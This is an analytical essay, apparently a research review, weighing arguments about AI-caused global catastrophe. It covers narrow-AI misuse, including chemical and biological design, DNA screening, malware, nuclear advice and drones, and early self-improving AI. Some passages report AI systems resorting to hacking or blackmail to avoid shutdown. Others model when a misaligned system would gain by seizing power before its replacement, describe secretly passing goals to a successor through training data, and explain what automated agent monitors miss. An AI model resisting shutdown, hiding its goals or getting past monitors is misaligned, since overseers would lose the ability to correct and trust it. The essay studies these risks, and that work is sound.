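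Slow adoption does not make a takeover impossible, because a single system in one laboratory could carry one out if it became powerful enough, even if many factories had not adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this because their arguments about the economy and safety are separate. They explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their view of jobs depends on slow adoption, while their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Someone could therefore agree with them that most jobs will change slowly and still fear a takeover.

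They also deny that self-improvement would be enough. An AI that redesigned its own software would still need permission to run a power station, and would still have to wait for the results of a five-year drug trial. The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could help remove such obstacles, for instance by influencing the officials who impose them. The dispute about speed therefore depends partly on how persuasive an AI could be.

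### Would lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary testing would stop a paperclip-making AI long before it became dangerous. If someone sent a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off. No organisation would put such a system in charge of anything important, because a system has to work well on small tasks before it is given larger ones.

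Testing works well against an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that understands them and has other aims. A test can catch a robot that steals on its first errand, but a robot that behaves perfectly until it controls the warehouse will pass every test before then. Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn describes this second kind of AI, whose good behaviour while it is weak can't be used to predict what it will do when it is strong.

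Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and they can use other AIs to look for signs of deceit. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research, a non-profit group, in which AI systems resorted to hacking or blackmail to avoid being shut down. The tests are worrying because they suggest such behaviour can arise unintentionally. But they also provide some evidence that deception can be caught, since researchers noticed the behaviour in systems too weak to succeed, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would hope to find it.

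The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human level, but sees them as a way to buy time, not as a lasting solution. A company can protect itself from criminals with spam filters and good passwords. An intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, because technical security will not stop every traitor. On this view, people would likewise eventually need to know that a superintelligence was on their side, since they could not rely on restraining it.

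Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complain that the book leaves out the period when AI is more capable than today's but not yet able to defeat humanity. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk Magazine*, found that it did not fully explain its premises. Leaving out this intermediate period matters because Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident that the first attempt will fail. If the period lasted several years, researchers could study a series of increasingly capable systems and use each to help check the next. A system slightly weaker than a superintelligence would provide much more informative evidence than a chatbot.

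Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that, however gradual the progress, there must still be a first system capable of winning. Until then, engineers can test their methods only on systems that would lose if they rebelled, and a clever system would know it would lose. This is a strong reason to doubt that testing could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but a weaker reason to expect disaster. Engineers sometimes get a new design right the first time, and they would do so more often if they had learned from earlier systems that closely resembled the final one. How much they could learn depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, so the third premise is much less persuasive without the second.

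### Would there be a second chance?

Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the extinction doctrine believe switching on an unaligned superintelligence would be irreversible. People could not change its goals afterwards because it would resist, and by assumption it would be better than they are at getting its way.

The fourth premise, that failure would be final, follows almost automatically if "failure" means losing control to something that can defeat all of humanity. But a superintelligence might have a small flaw and still accept correction, as a good employee does. Another AI might also stop a superintelligence that resisted correction. Turchin and Denkenberger note that the makers of an escaped AI might still have its source code and could run a second copy to hunt down the first. People would then depend on the second AI's loyalty, and the two might fight a destructive war,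 but the failure would not be immediately final. The premise is most convincing when one AI is far ahead of all the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero but might find out through research. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war different, because no measurement today could reveal whether one will happen in the next decade.

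The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. The project also recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed the risk of a COVID-19 pandemic because it had not yet happened.

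The comparison with the asteroid has another weakness. Astronomers could measure YR4's path years in advance, but if the four premises are true, people might not find out whether a superintelligence would take over until it did. Research on weaker systems could answer the question sooner only if their behaviour were a good guide to that of stronger ones, and according to the third premise, it is not.

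Even if all four premises are true, concluding that earlier disasters matter less requires a further judgement about what makes a catastrophe bad. A plague that killed nine people in ten would leave some 800 million survivors. Extinction would be far worse than that plague to someone who cares mainly about the generations that might follow, but the plague would be nine-tenths as bad as extinction to someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

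Survivors of an AI disaster might still have the computers and the trained models, but far fewer engineers who understood them and weaker governments to restrain whoever used them next. The first disaster might therefore increase the chance of a later one that humanity could not survive.

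## Could narrow AI cause a global catastrophe?

Narrow AI can do little on its own. A program that designs molecules has no laboratory to make them in, and one that finds software flaws does not run a power station. To cause a global catastrophe, narrow AI would have to supply a missing piece to something that can already kill on a huge scale, such as a pathogen, a nuclear arsenal or a long failure of the food supply. The risk therefore depends as much on laboratories, armies and electricity companies as on the AI.

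Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the focus on AGI leads people to ignore more immediate threats, because expertise in one dangerous field is enough for a disaster. AI has advanced unevenly, and if this continues, the first dangers to whole societies should come from systems that are superhuman at one harmful thing and mediocre at everything else. That is a good reason not to tie safety rules to AGI. But the article's main example is a malicious expert who uses a biological model to develop a weapon, and the model can be narrow because the expert does much of the work, including what the model can't do.

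### Specialised tools and general models

Turchin and Denkenberger mostly had specialised programs in mind. A biological design tool, for example, learns from known proteins or other molecules and proposes new ones, but it can't tell a beginner how to keep cells alive in a dish. A language model can explain that and also answer questions about tax law, so it is not narrow, though someone can use it for a narrow and harmful purpose.

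A design tool may let an expert make something no expert could make before, while a language model is more likely to help a beginner do what experts can already do. The two also need different precautions, because a company that runs a language model for its customers can refuse dangerous requests, whereas researchers often share design tools as free software that anyone can run.

In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger predicted that a narrow program would scan a victim's email and write a message convincingly imitating a colleague, without fully understanding the language. Language models can now do this, but they are general rather than narrow. Much of the recent evidence also concerns general models, so it bears only indirectly on specialised tools. General models and specialised tools may also work together, since a general model can operate a design tool for someone who doesn't know how.

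### Chemical weapons

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration with a specialised tool. Researchers took a drug-design model that normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic, and made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, it generated tens of thousands of candidates. These included known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

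The researchers withheld operational details and published the result as a warning. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from Lentzos's university, King's College London, called it a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs. The experiment shows how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but because nobody made or tested the molecules, it doesn't show that they would be deadlier than existing ones.

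von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already had enough chemical-warfare agents without AI's help. History supports him. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained chemists and plenty of money, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people and injured thousands. Sarin had existed since the 1930s, and the cult's difficulty lay in making and spreading it, so a list of new molecules would have been of little use.

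A successful chemical attack tends to stay local because poison doesn't reproduce. An attacker would need roughly ten times as much poison, released in many more places, to kill ten times as many people. A worldwide catastrophe would require producing and delivering poison on the scale of a state at war, which an AI that only designs molecules can't do.

### Could AI help a beginner make a virus?

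A pathogen can spread without further help from the attacker. If each infected person infects *R* others, a single case leads to *R*ⁿ new cases in the *n*th round of infection. When *R* is 2, the thirtieth round has more than a billion. The same arithmetic shows how to stop it, because an outbreak shrinks once each case leads to fewer than one more:

share of infections to prevent > 1 − 1 ÷ *R*

Vaccines, masks and isolation would have to prevent more than half of infections when *R* is 2, and more than two-thirds when *R* is 3. A man-made pathogen would cause a global catastrophe only if someone made and released it, it spread well and killed a large share of those it infected, and the response failed. These conditions are hard to meet together. The 1918 flu was a worldwide disaster, but it killed less than a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie put the deaths at 50 to 100 million, about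 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive.

AI could make the first of these conditions easier to meet. Language models now score higher than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. This does not show that the models help beginners do laboratory work, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

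Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so the results do not merely reflect refusals.

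Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain even that gap. People in the AI group also tended to get further before they failed, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

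The trial had only nine successes in all, so its main comparison could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but it makes a tenfold benefit very unlikely for these models and users.

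Small benefits can compound over a long project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make success at all three 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this. They estimated that AI made completing all three main tasks 1.32 times as likely, and this estimate was even more uncertain.

The participants' difficulties help explain why good test scores did not lead to good laboratory work. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Yet more than half of the internet group grew cells without AI or a teacher. The need for practical skill is therefore a weaker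 barrier at some steps than biologists had assumed, even if it remains a strong one at others.

The participants' tasks were easier than a terrorist's in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide from the police. In other ways, the trial understates the danger. It used models from mid-2025, and better ones have since appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also tested beginners, so it does not show what a trained biologist could do with a specialised design tool, which is closer to what worried Turchin and Denkenberger.

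### Checking who orders DNA

Biologists who want a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company, which gives the company a chance to stop a dangerous order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how such screening came to matter. In 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had made poliovirus without starting from a sample of the virus, as a warning that terrorists might do the same. Some companies soon began checking orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Others did not, and in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter using an invented company name had a small fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, sent to a house in London.

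Design tools threaten this defence because they can propose a protein that may work like a dangerous one but look quite different to the screening software. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test in which Wittmann and colleagues got some redesigned sequences past at least one screening program. They then wrote a patch that caught 97 per cent of such sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a harder test of four patched programs. Two did well without further changes, and upgrades improved the others.

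The 3 per cent that escaped the patch might not all be usable weapons. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that laboratory tests have confirmed the function of only some of these redesigned proteins, so nobody yet knows whether the rest work. The same design methods can help defenders. Scientists have used them to make proteins that bind to influenza and to the virus that causes COVID-19, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* suggests these proteins could lead to treatments.

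The larger gap has been in the law. American guidance was voluntary from 2010 until a 2023 executive order made it a condition of federal funding, which another order reversed in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the government issued new rules. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who must check both the customer and the order. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

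They do not reach privately funded buyers, other countries or equipment that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA, so she would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make all suppliers of synthetic genes screen their orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress for such a law, and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, makes the same case.

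Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers would adopt the standards of an American screening law to keep selling to American customers. Screening is attractive because it works whether the attacker got help from a language model, a design tool or a textbook. An AI company's refusals cannot replace it, because they only block help from that company's own models.

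### Self-spreading malicious software

A computer virus with some AI in it could find flaws in many kinds of machine, adapt itself to each, and trick people into installing it. Turchin and Denkenberger thought such a virus could become a global danger by infecting machines all over the world, or by infecting a few that can do worldwide harm, such as those that control nuclear weapons.

Infrastructure is the more likely target for the first kind of attack. Power stations, transport and food producers used to run without computers, but many no longer can. If the computers stayed off, people would run short of food, heating and medicine. Dams and stores of spent nuclear fuel would also become dangerous without regular maintenance.

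Whether a software failure becomes a catastrophe depends mostly on how long systems stay off. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. One mistake in a widely used program caused failures around the world within hours, which supports the claim that shared software creates a shared weakness. But technicians knew the cause, could repair each machine by hand, and restored most of them within days.

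If technicians repair a tenth of the remaining broken systems each day, about 4 per cent (0.9³⁰) are still broken after 30 days. If they repair only 2 per cent a day, because fuel, telephones and spare parts are also unavailable, about 55 per cent are still broken. The first case would mean a terrible few weeks, while the second could lead to famine, even though the attack was the same size.

This makes repair the most promising way to prevent a catastrophe. Manual controls, spare equipment and offline copies of software would help whether the cause was a human attacker, a narrow AI or an honest mistake. AI also helps people find flaws in order to fix them. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that antivirus companies could prepare if AI viruses appeared gradually, and that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, but they fear a sudden advance that leaves no time for either.

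The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more optimistic about such failures. He accepts that a single bug or virus could do great damage if one AI system ran an essential service, but he considers this a fairly predictable problem that ordinary precautions should handle, especially since people already distrust AI. He is similarly optimistic about other dangers from narrow AI. He expects people to learn to avoid addictive AI, just as many avoid heroin because they know it is addictive. He also expects governments to ban the strongest forms of AI manipulation quickly, and people to use protective tools much as they use spam filters.

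Ngo's argument is convincing for accidents, since companies and regulators can learn from small failures before a large one. It is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for weaknesses that ordinary precautions have missed. AI agents have already broken into real organisations' computers, but stopping a continent's food supply for months would be much harder, because an attacker would have to defeat repair efforts as well as computer security.

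### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear weapons already exist, so AI could cause a nuclear catastrophe just by contributing to a decision to use them. Turchin and Denkenberger note that an early-warning alert sets off a chain of planned steps and leaves only minutes for the most important decision. They add that computer errors have been a leading cause of past near misses, and that quick human intervention prevented war.

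Probability explains why human doubt is so valuable. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but it also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

An officer who dismissed every missile alarm would be right about 99 times in 100. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false computer warning of an American missile attack. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 91 per cent of alarms would still be false, but officers might trust them more.

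A second, independent warning system would help far more. On the same figures, if both systems gave an alarm, the attack would be real about 99 per cent of the time. But if one AI interpreted the data from both, a single misreading could trigger both alarms, so their agreement would be very weak evidence of an attack. Keeping the systems separate may therefore matter more than improving either one.

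Another danger is that leaders will take bad advice from an AI in a crisis. Several experiments have tested how language models behave in such situations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three models as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in most of its games: 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

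All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because random accidents built into the game replaced its choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 was already close to all-out war in these games, having chosen a broad nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other. It used tactical weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of its games without one.

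Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked them to choose from a fixed list of options. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers on escalation, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

The two results differ partly because Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A player with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the game itself, where each move provoked a reply and the crisis could get steadily worse. In that respect a real crisis is more like the game than like a single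 answer, although a real leader does not start over after losing.

The models' advice was also inconsistent, which makes it a poor guide to decisions about war, whatever the average answer. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

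Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of the discussion can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear power against an opponent that could not strike back. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Four other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. But Touchent framed the problem as a board game in which launching guaranteed a win, told the models to win, and did not mention civilians. The test is therefore better evidence that a model's restraint can be fragile than of what the model would advise a president.

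None of these experiments put a model in charge of real weapons, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For a model's bad advice to cause a catastrophe, staff would have to pass it on, a leader would have to follow it, and the other side would probably have to retaliate. The human decision is the obvious place to stop the process, but it would be a much weaker safeguard if the leader had only five minutes to decide and saw only the information in an AI's summary.

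### Autonomous weapons

Drones with AI that can find and attack targets don't each need a pilot, so one person might launch thousands. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine a large robotic army that attacks people because someone gave it the wrong command.

The obstacle to a global catastrophe caused by drones or a robotic army is physical scale. If one drone in ten killed someone, killing a tenth of humanity would take eight billion drones. Each would need a battery, a weapon and a way to get near its target while people shot at it, jammed it or stayed indoors. A robotic army would need fuel, ammunition and repairs, so people who survived its first attack could try to cut off its supplies. Turchin and Denkenberger considered small killer drones unlikely to cause a global catastrophe directly.

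They thought such weapons were more likely to make the world less stable. A government might start a drone war more readily than a nuclear one, and it might attack anonymously or make the attack look like someone else's. The victim could then retaliate against the wrong country. Ngo takes this kind of danger more seriously than most of the others, and thinks the most pressing structural risk is a higher chance of war between great powers. On this path, the drones might kill relatively few people, and the nuclear war that followed would cause the catastrophe.

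Autonomous weapons could also keep a dictatorship in power, since it would no longer need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. If the dictatorship never ended, it would be an existential catastrophe even without mass killing. Controls on who can command such weapons would help prevent this, but air defences would do little to protect citizens from their own government's drones.

### Could many attacks at once do what one could not?

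Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a narrow AI virus confined to one domain would not cause extinction, but they argue that many such viruses might strike at once. They call this a "multi-pandemic" and apply the idea to both biological and computer viruses.

Coincidence alone would almost never produce this. If five unrelated attacks each had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any month, all five would fall in the same month about once in ten billion months. The reply therefore depends on a common cause, such as one attacker who plans everything, a flaw that many systems share, or a war in which several countries use the weapons they have prepared.

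War is perhaps the most realistic of these. In 2017 software called NotPetya, which several governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost them billions of dollars. Its makers may not have intended it to spread so far. In a larger war, several states might release such software within days of one another, while their armies relied on AI to warn of attacks and identify targets.

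Even simultaneous attacks would not easily kill everyone. Suppose that each of *k* pathogens kills a share *d* of the people still alive:

survivors = population × (1 − *d*)ᵏ

If five pathogens each killed half of the people still alive, 250 million of today's eight billion would remain. That would be by far the worst disaster in history and might well end civilisation, so it could meet the 2018 definition of a catastrophe. But extinction would take more than thirty such pathogens, and each would have to reach every isolated island and research station. The formula is too simple, because survivors would become more careful after the first outbreak, which would lower *d*, but they would also have fewer doctors and less food, which would raise it.

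The other difficulty is that an attacker would need both the means and the motive. Releasing many pathogens and disabling many kinds of computer at the same moment would take a large, skilled organisation that could keep a secret. A state could build one, but its own people would be among the victims. A small group that wanted everyone dead would have the motive but not the staff. AI could make up for the missing staff if it could plan the whole operation, solve unexpected problems in several fields and keep all the parts on schedule, but a system that could do all that would no longer be narrow.

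## What is distinctive about the danger from an early self-improving system?

Young AI, which already improves itself but is only slightly more capable than people, might supply both the motive and the plan for a catastrophe. When narrow AI contributes to one, people supply the motive and most of the plan. Turchin and Denkenberger think young AI's weakness would make it dangerous. It could not yet defeat humanity cleanly, and its owners could switch it off or a rival AI could overtake it before it grew stronger. It might therefore prefer a crude, destructive plan to waiting.

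### Why different goals lead to the same first steps

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Someone who wants to open a restaurant and someone who wants to sail round the world both need money first. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any final goal would give an advanced AI the same few instrumental goals, which he called "basic AI drives". Suppose an AI's only goal were to win at chess. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win while it is off, and to take over more computers, which would help it find better moves. It would also resist changes to its goal, because it would win fewer games if it pursued something else.

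Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that an AI would behave in much the same way at first whether its final goal was paperclips, printed smiles or true benevolence. It would not yet have the time or resources to pursue that goal, so it would try to survive, become more capable and prepare to defend itself, perhaps with weapons. A benevolent AI might choose a gentler method, but only if this did not endanger its eventual success.

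They even suggest that a benevolent AI might threaten to destroy humanity to gain power. Suppose it believed that a trillion people would live good lives under its rule. A threat with a 1 per cent chance of success and a 99 per cent chance of extinction would then yield ten billion good lives on average, more than the eight billion people alive today.

This conclusion applies only to an AI that adds up benefits and harms and accepts no other limit. An AI that also refused to threaten people, or wanted them to be able to correct it, would reject the plan however large its net benefit. The wider argument shows only what would be useful to an AI, and agents don't always pursue what would be useful. The chess engine Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from closing it, because it considers only chess moves. Omohundro's reasoning applies to systems that make plans in the real world and care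 about results some way into the future.

### Why a weaker system might do more damage

Turchin and Denkenberger see little danger from a young AI that has not yet escaped, though it could give harmful advice, or falsely warn of a coming disaster and ask to be freed to prevent it. If it escaped, they expect it would hide while it improved itself and gathered resources. People would search for it and might try to stop it by shutting down the internet, cutting off electricity worldwide or even using nuclear weapons, which could itself be a catastrophe.

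An early self-improving AI could not spend long looking for an elegant plan. Turchin and Denkenberger think it could provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple biological weapon or release a computer virus. A more advanced AI might build microscopic machines and take over without killing anyone. On this account, the danger to human life could fall as the AI became more capable.

Turchin and Denkenberger give three reasons why a young AI might try to kill everyone: people could threaten it, people could build a rival, and people are hard to predict. But an AI only slightly above human level would still run on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so it would soon stop running if everyone died. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that it might need people as workers for a while, which weakens their argument that it might kill everyone early on. An AI with enough robots to replace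 those workers would already be close to ruling the world.

A limited disaster, such as a war that destroyed its rivals' laboratories but spared its own data centres, would serve an early-stage AI better than a total one. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. It could also escalate beyond what the AI intended, because a system not much cleverer than people might be no better than they are at predicting where a war would stop.

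In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) questions whether an AI would need to hurry at all, since it has no need to run away from owners who give it all the improvements and hardware it needs, or to build weapons if a government has put it in charge of existing ones. The 2018 paper had already said that an AI that cooperated with its owners would have an advantage, because it would not have to use resources on hiding or fighting. It could cooperate until it was a full superintelligence and only then rebel, which would make the catastrophe late-stage. A young AI therefore has a reason to attack early only if it expects a rival to overtake it or its owners to replace it while it cooperates.

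### How far apart would rivals finish?

The estimate of a week between rival AIs assumes that 100 teams will succeed at evenly spaced times over two years. Real teams would not take turns so neatly. If each team were equally likely to finish on any of the 730 days, independently of the others, the chance that a second team would finish within 30 days of the first is

chance = 1 − (1 − 30 ÷ 730)ⁿ

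where *n* is the number of teams.

| Number of teams | Gap if evenly spaced | Chance of a rival within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 98% |
| 10 | 73 days | 34% |
| 5 | 146 days | 19% |

In a race between five teams, the winner would usually lead by months, but about one time in five its lead would be shorter. Whether the lead is long enough also depends on what the first AI must do before the others catch up. Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that a week would be enough, partly because an AI must test each new version of itself. If it needed a year and the teams were evenly spaced, two of the other four would catch up before it finished. If it needed only a day, it would probably finish before any other team caught up, even in a race between 100 teams.

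The figure of 100 was the middle of three rough counts by Turchin and Denkenberger, who thought there were about ten main players such as Google, around 100 groups and start-ups trying to build AGI, and probably thousands of individuals. They gave no evidence that all 100 groups were within two years of one another. By 2026 training a leading model cost so much that there were few plausible contenders, so the smaller numbers in the table are more realistic.

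Those few contenders are close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their scores on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI was 8 points behind, Google 9 and OpenAI 22, while Alibaba trailed by 54 and DeepSeek by 79. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time.

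Votes do not measure how many days one company is ahead of another. The estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months is a better guide to time, but it is little help in judging the gaps between the leaders. Public rankings also leave out unreleased systems. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models in autumn 2026 that were better than anything the public had seen. A young AI inside one company might know as little about its rivals as outsiders do, and might act rashly out of fear of a competitor that was in fact far behind.

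Turchin and Denkenberger add that the first team to launch may provoke others to launch before they are ready. They say the races to patent the telephone and to bring back samples from the Moon were each decided by hours. Other races were less close; the Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

Having fewer teams would give the leading AI a longer lead. With a five-month lead, it would have less reason to start a war to stop its rivals, but more time to take control before anyone could challenge it.

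### Would an AI act before its replacement arrived?

An early AI system's most immediate rival might be its own developers' next model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, according to Infobae. A misaligned system that expected a successor with different goals might try to seize power while it still could, even with a poor chance of success.

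Let *p* be its chance of success now and *P* its chance later, when it would be stronger. Let *s* be the chance that the system, or a successor with the same goals, will still be there to try. If it cares only about succeeding, it should act now when

*p* > *s* × *P*

Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding if it attacks now and would have a 40 per cent chance in two years. It should attack now only if *s*, the chance that it or its goals survive until then, is below 5 per cent. A desperate attack therefore makes sense only if the system is almost certain to be replaced by one that doesn't share its goals. It might not be, because developers often reuse data and training methods, and a new model could inherit some of the old one's goals.

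A system that worked on its own successor could also deliberately try to pass on its goals. It might alter the training data or recommend a method that it expected to preserve those goals. This would be safer for the system than an open attack and might be harder for people to notice.

A self-improving AI would face the same problem. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a "father" AI that creates and tests a "child" AI, then decides to delete it, and the child resists. An AI that could not be sure of its successor's goals might improve itself more cautiously, which would slow the takeoff. But if a rival were close behind, the AI might take the risk anyway, much as a company might shorten its safety tests.

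The prospect of being replaced could also make a system willing to bargain. Developers might promise to store a copy of it, or to spend some money on what it wants, if it admits its goals differ from theirs. Suppose the offer is worth 5 per cent of what the system would gain by taking over, and the system thinks there is a 60 per cent chance the developers will keep their word. The expected value of accepting is then 3 per cent of the value of a takeover, compared with 2 per cent for attacking. The developers would gain too, because they would learn about the problem while the system was still weak.

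Such a deal would be hard to make work. No court would enforce the promise, and a system whose developers routinely test it with invented situations might reasonably suspect that the offer was another test. The developers would struggle to tell a real confession from one the system made up to get the reward. A system whose goals left no room for people would also have little to gain from a compromise.

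All this assumes that the system cares about what happens after it is gone. A system that cared only about finishing its current task would lose nothing by being replaced next month. If a system did care, its plan could be dangerous even if it was unlikely to succeed. The plan might have only a 2 per cent chance of putting the system in control but a much higher chance of starting an epidemic or a war.

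### Could people notice bad goals in time?

Goertzel hoped that an AI would show bad goals before it learned to hide them. Hiding a goal plausibly takes more ability than having one, since the system must understand what people are looking for and behave well whenever they might be watching.

Turchin replied that some dangerous goals do not look bad at first. A system whose goal is to make exactly 1,000 paperclips and one whose goal is to make as many as possible behave identically until they have made 1,000. To tell them apart, someone would have to give each system enough wire for more than 1,000 and see which one stopped. This suggests that developers could usefully test a system by offering it more money, time or access than its task requires. But they can test only on a modest scale, and a system might stop at a million paperclips only because it had no way to make more.

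Goertzel's window also helps only if someone is watching the system during it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system looked for problems afterwards and sent about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automatic review each week, of which about 50 reached people.

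Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flagged one or two records in every 1,000. Together, these figures imply that the system examined 50 to 100 million records a week, and that staff received roughly one in every one or two million. Automatic monitoring makes sense on that scale, and it can catch familiar misconduct, such as an attempt to copy secret files. It is less suited to finding a goal that looks harmless, because nobody has specified what the monitor should look for.

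### What if neither the AI nor the people are very competent?

Most takeover stories feature a brilliant AI, and even the young AI in the 2018 story plans well under pressure. In March 2026, Kendiukhov argued in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) that researchers neglect scenarios in which a moderately intelligent AI does terrible harm to a civilisation that responds badly. Kendiukhov thinks we should consider these as well as the usual question of whether a very intelligent AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation.

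In one of Kendiukhov's examples, AIs slightly better than people at science work on a dangerous virus, helped by humans who sympathise with them. The work is slow, and some of it appears on public forums. The people who are alarmed can't stop it, and those who could are busy or think the danger is exaggerated. In other examples, a government orders a company to switch off its safety filters, a company rejects a precaution because it would raise costs by 2 per cent, and a laboratory's secrets reach a group that takes no precautions.

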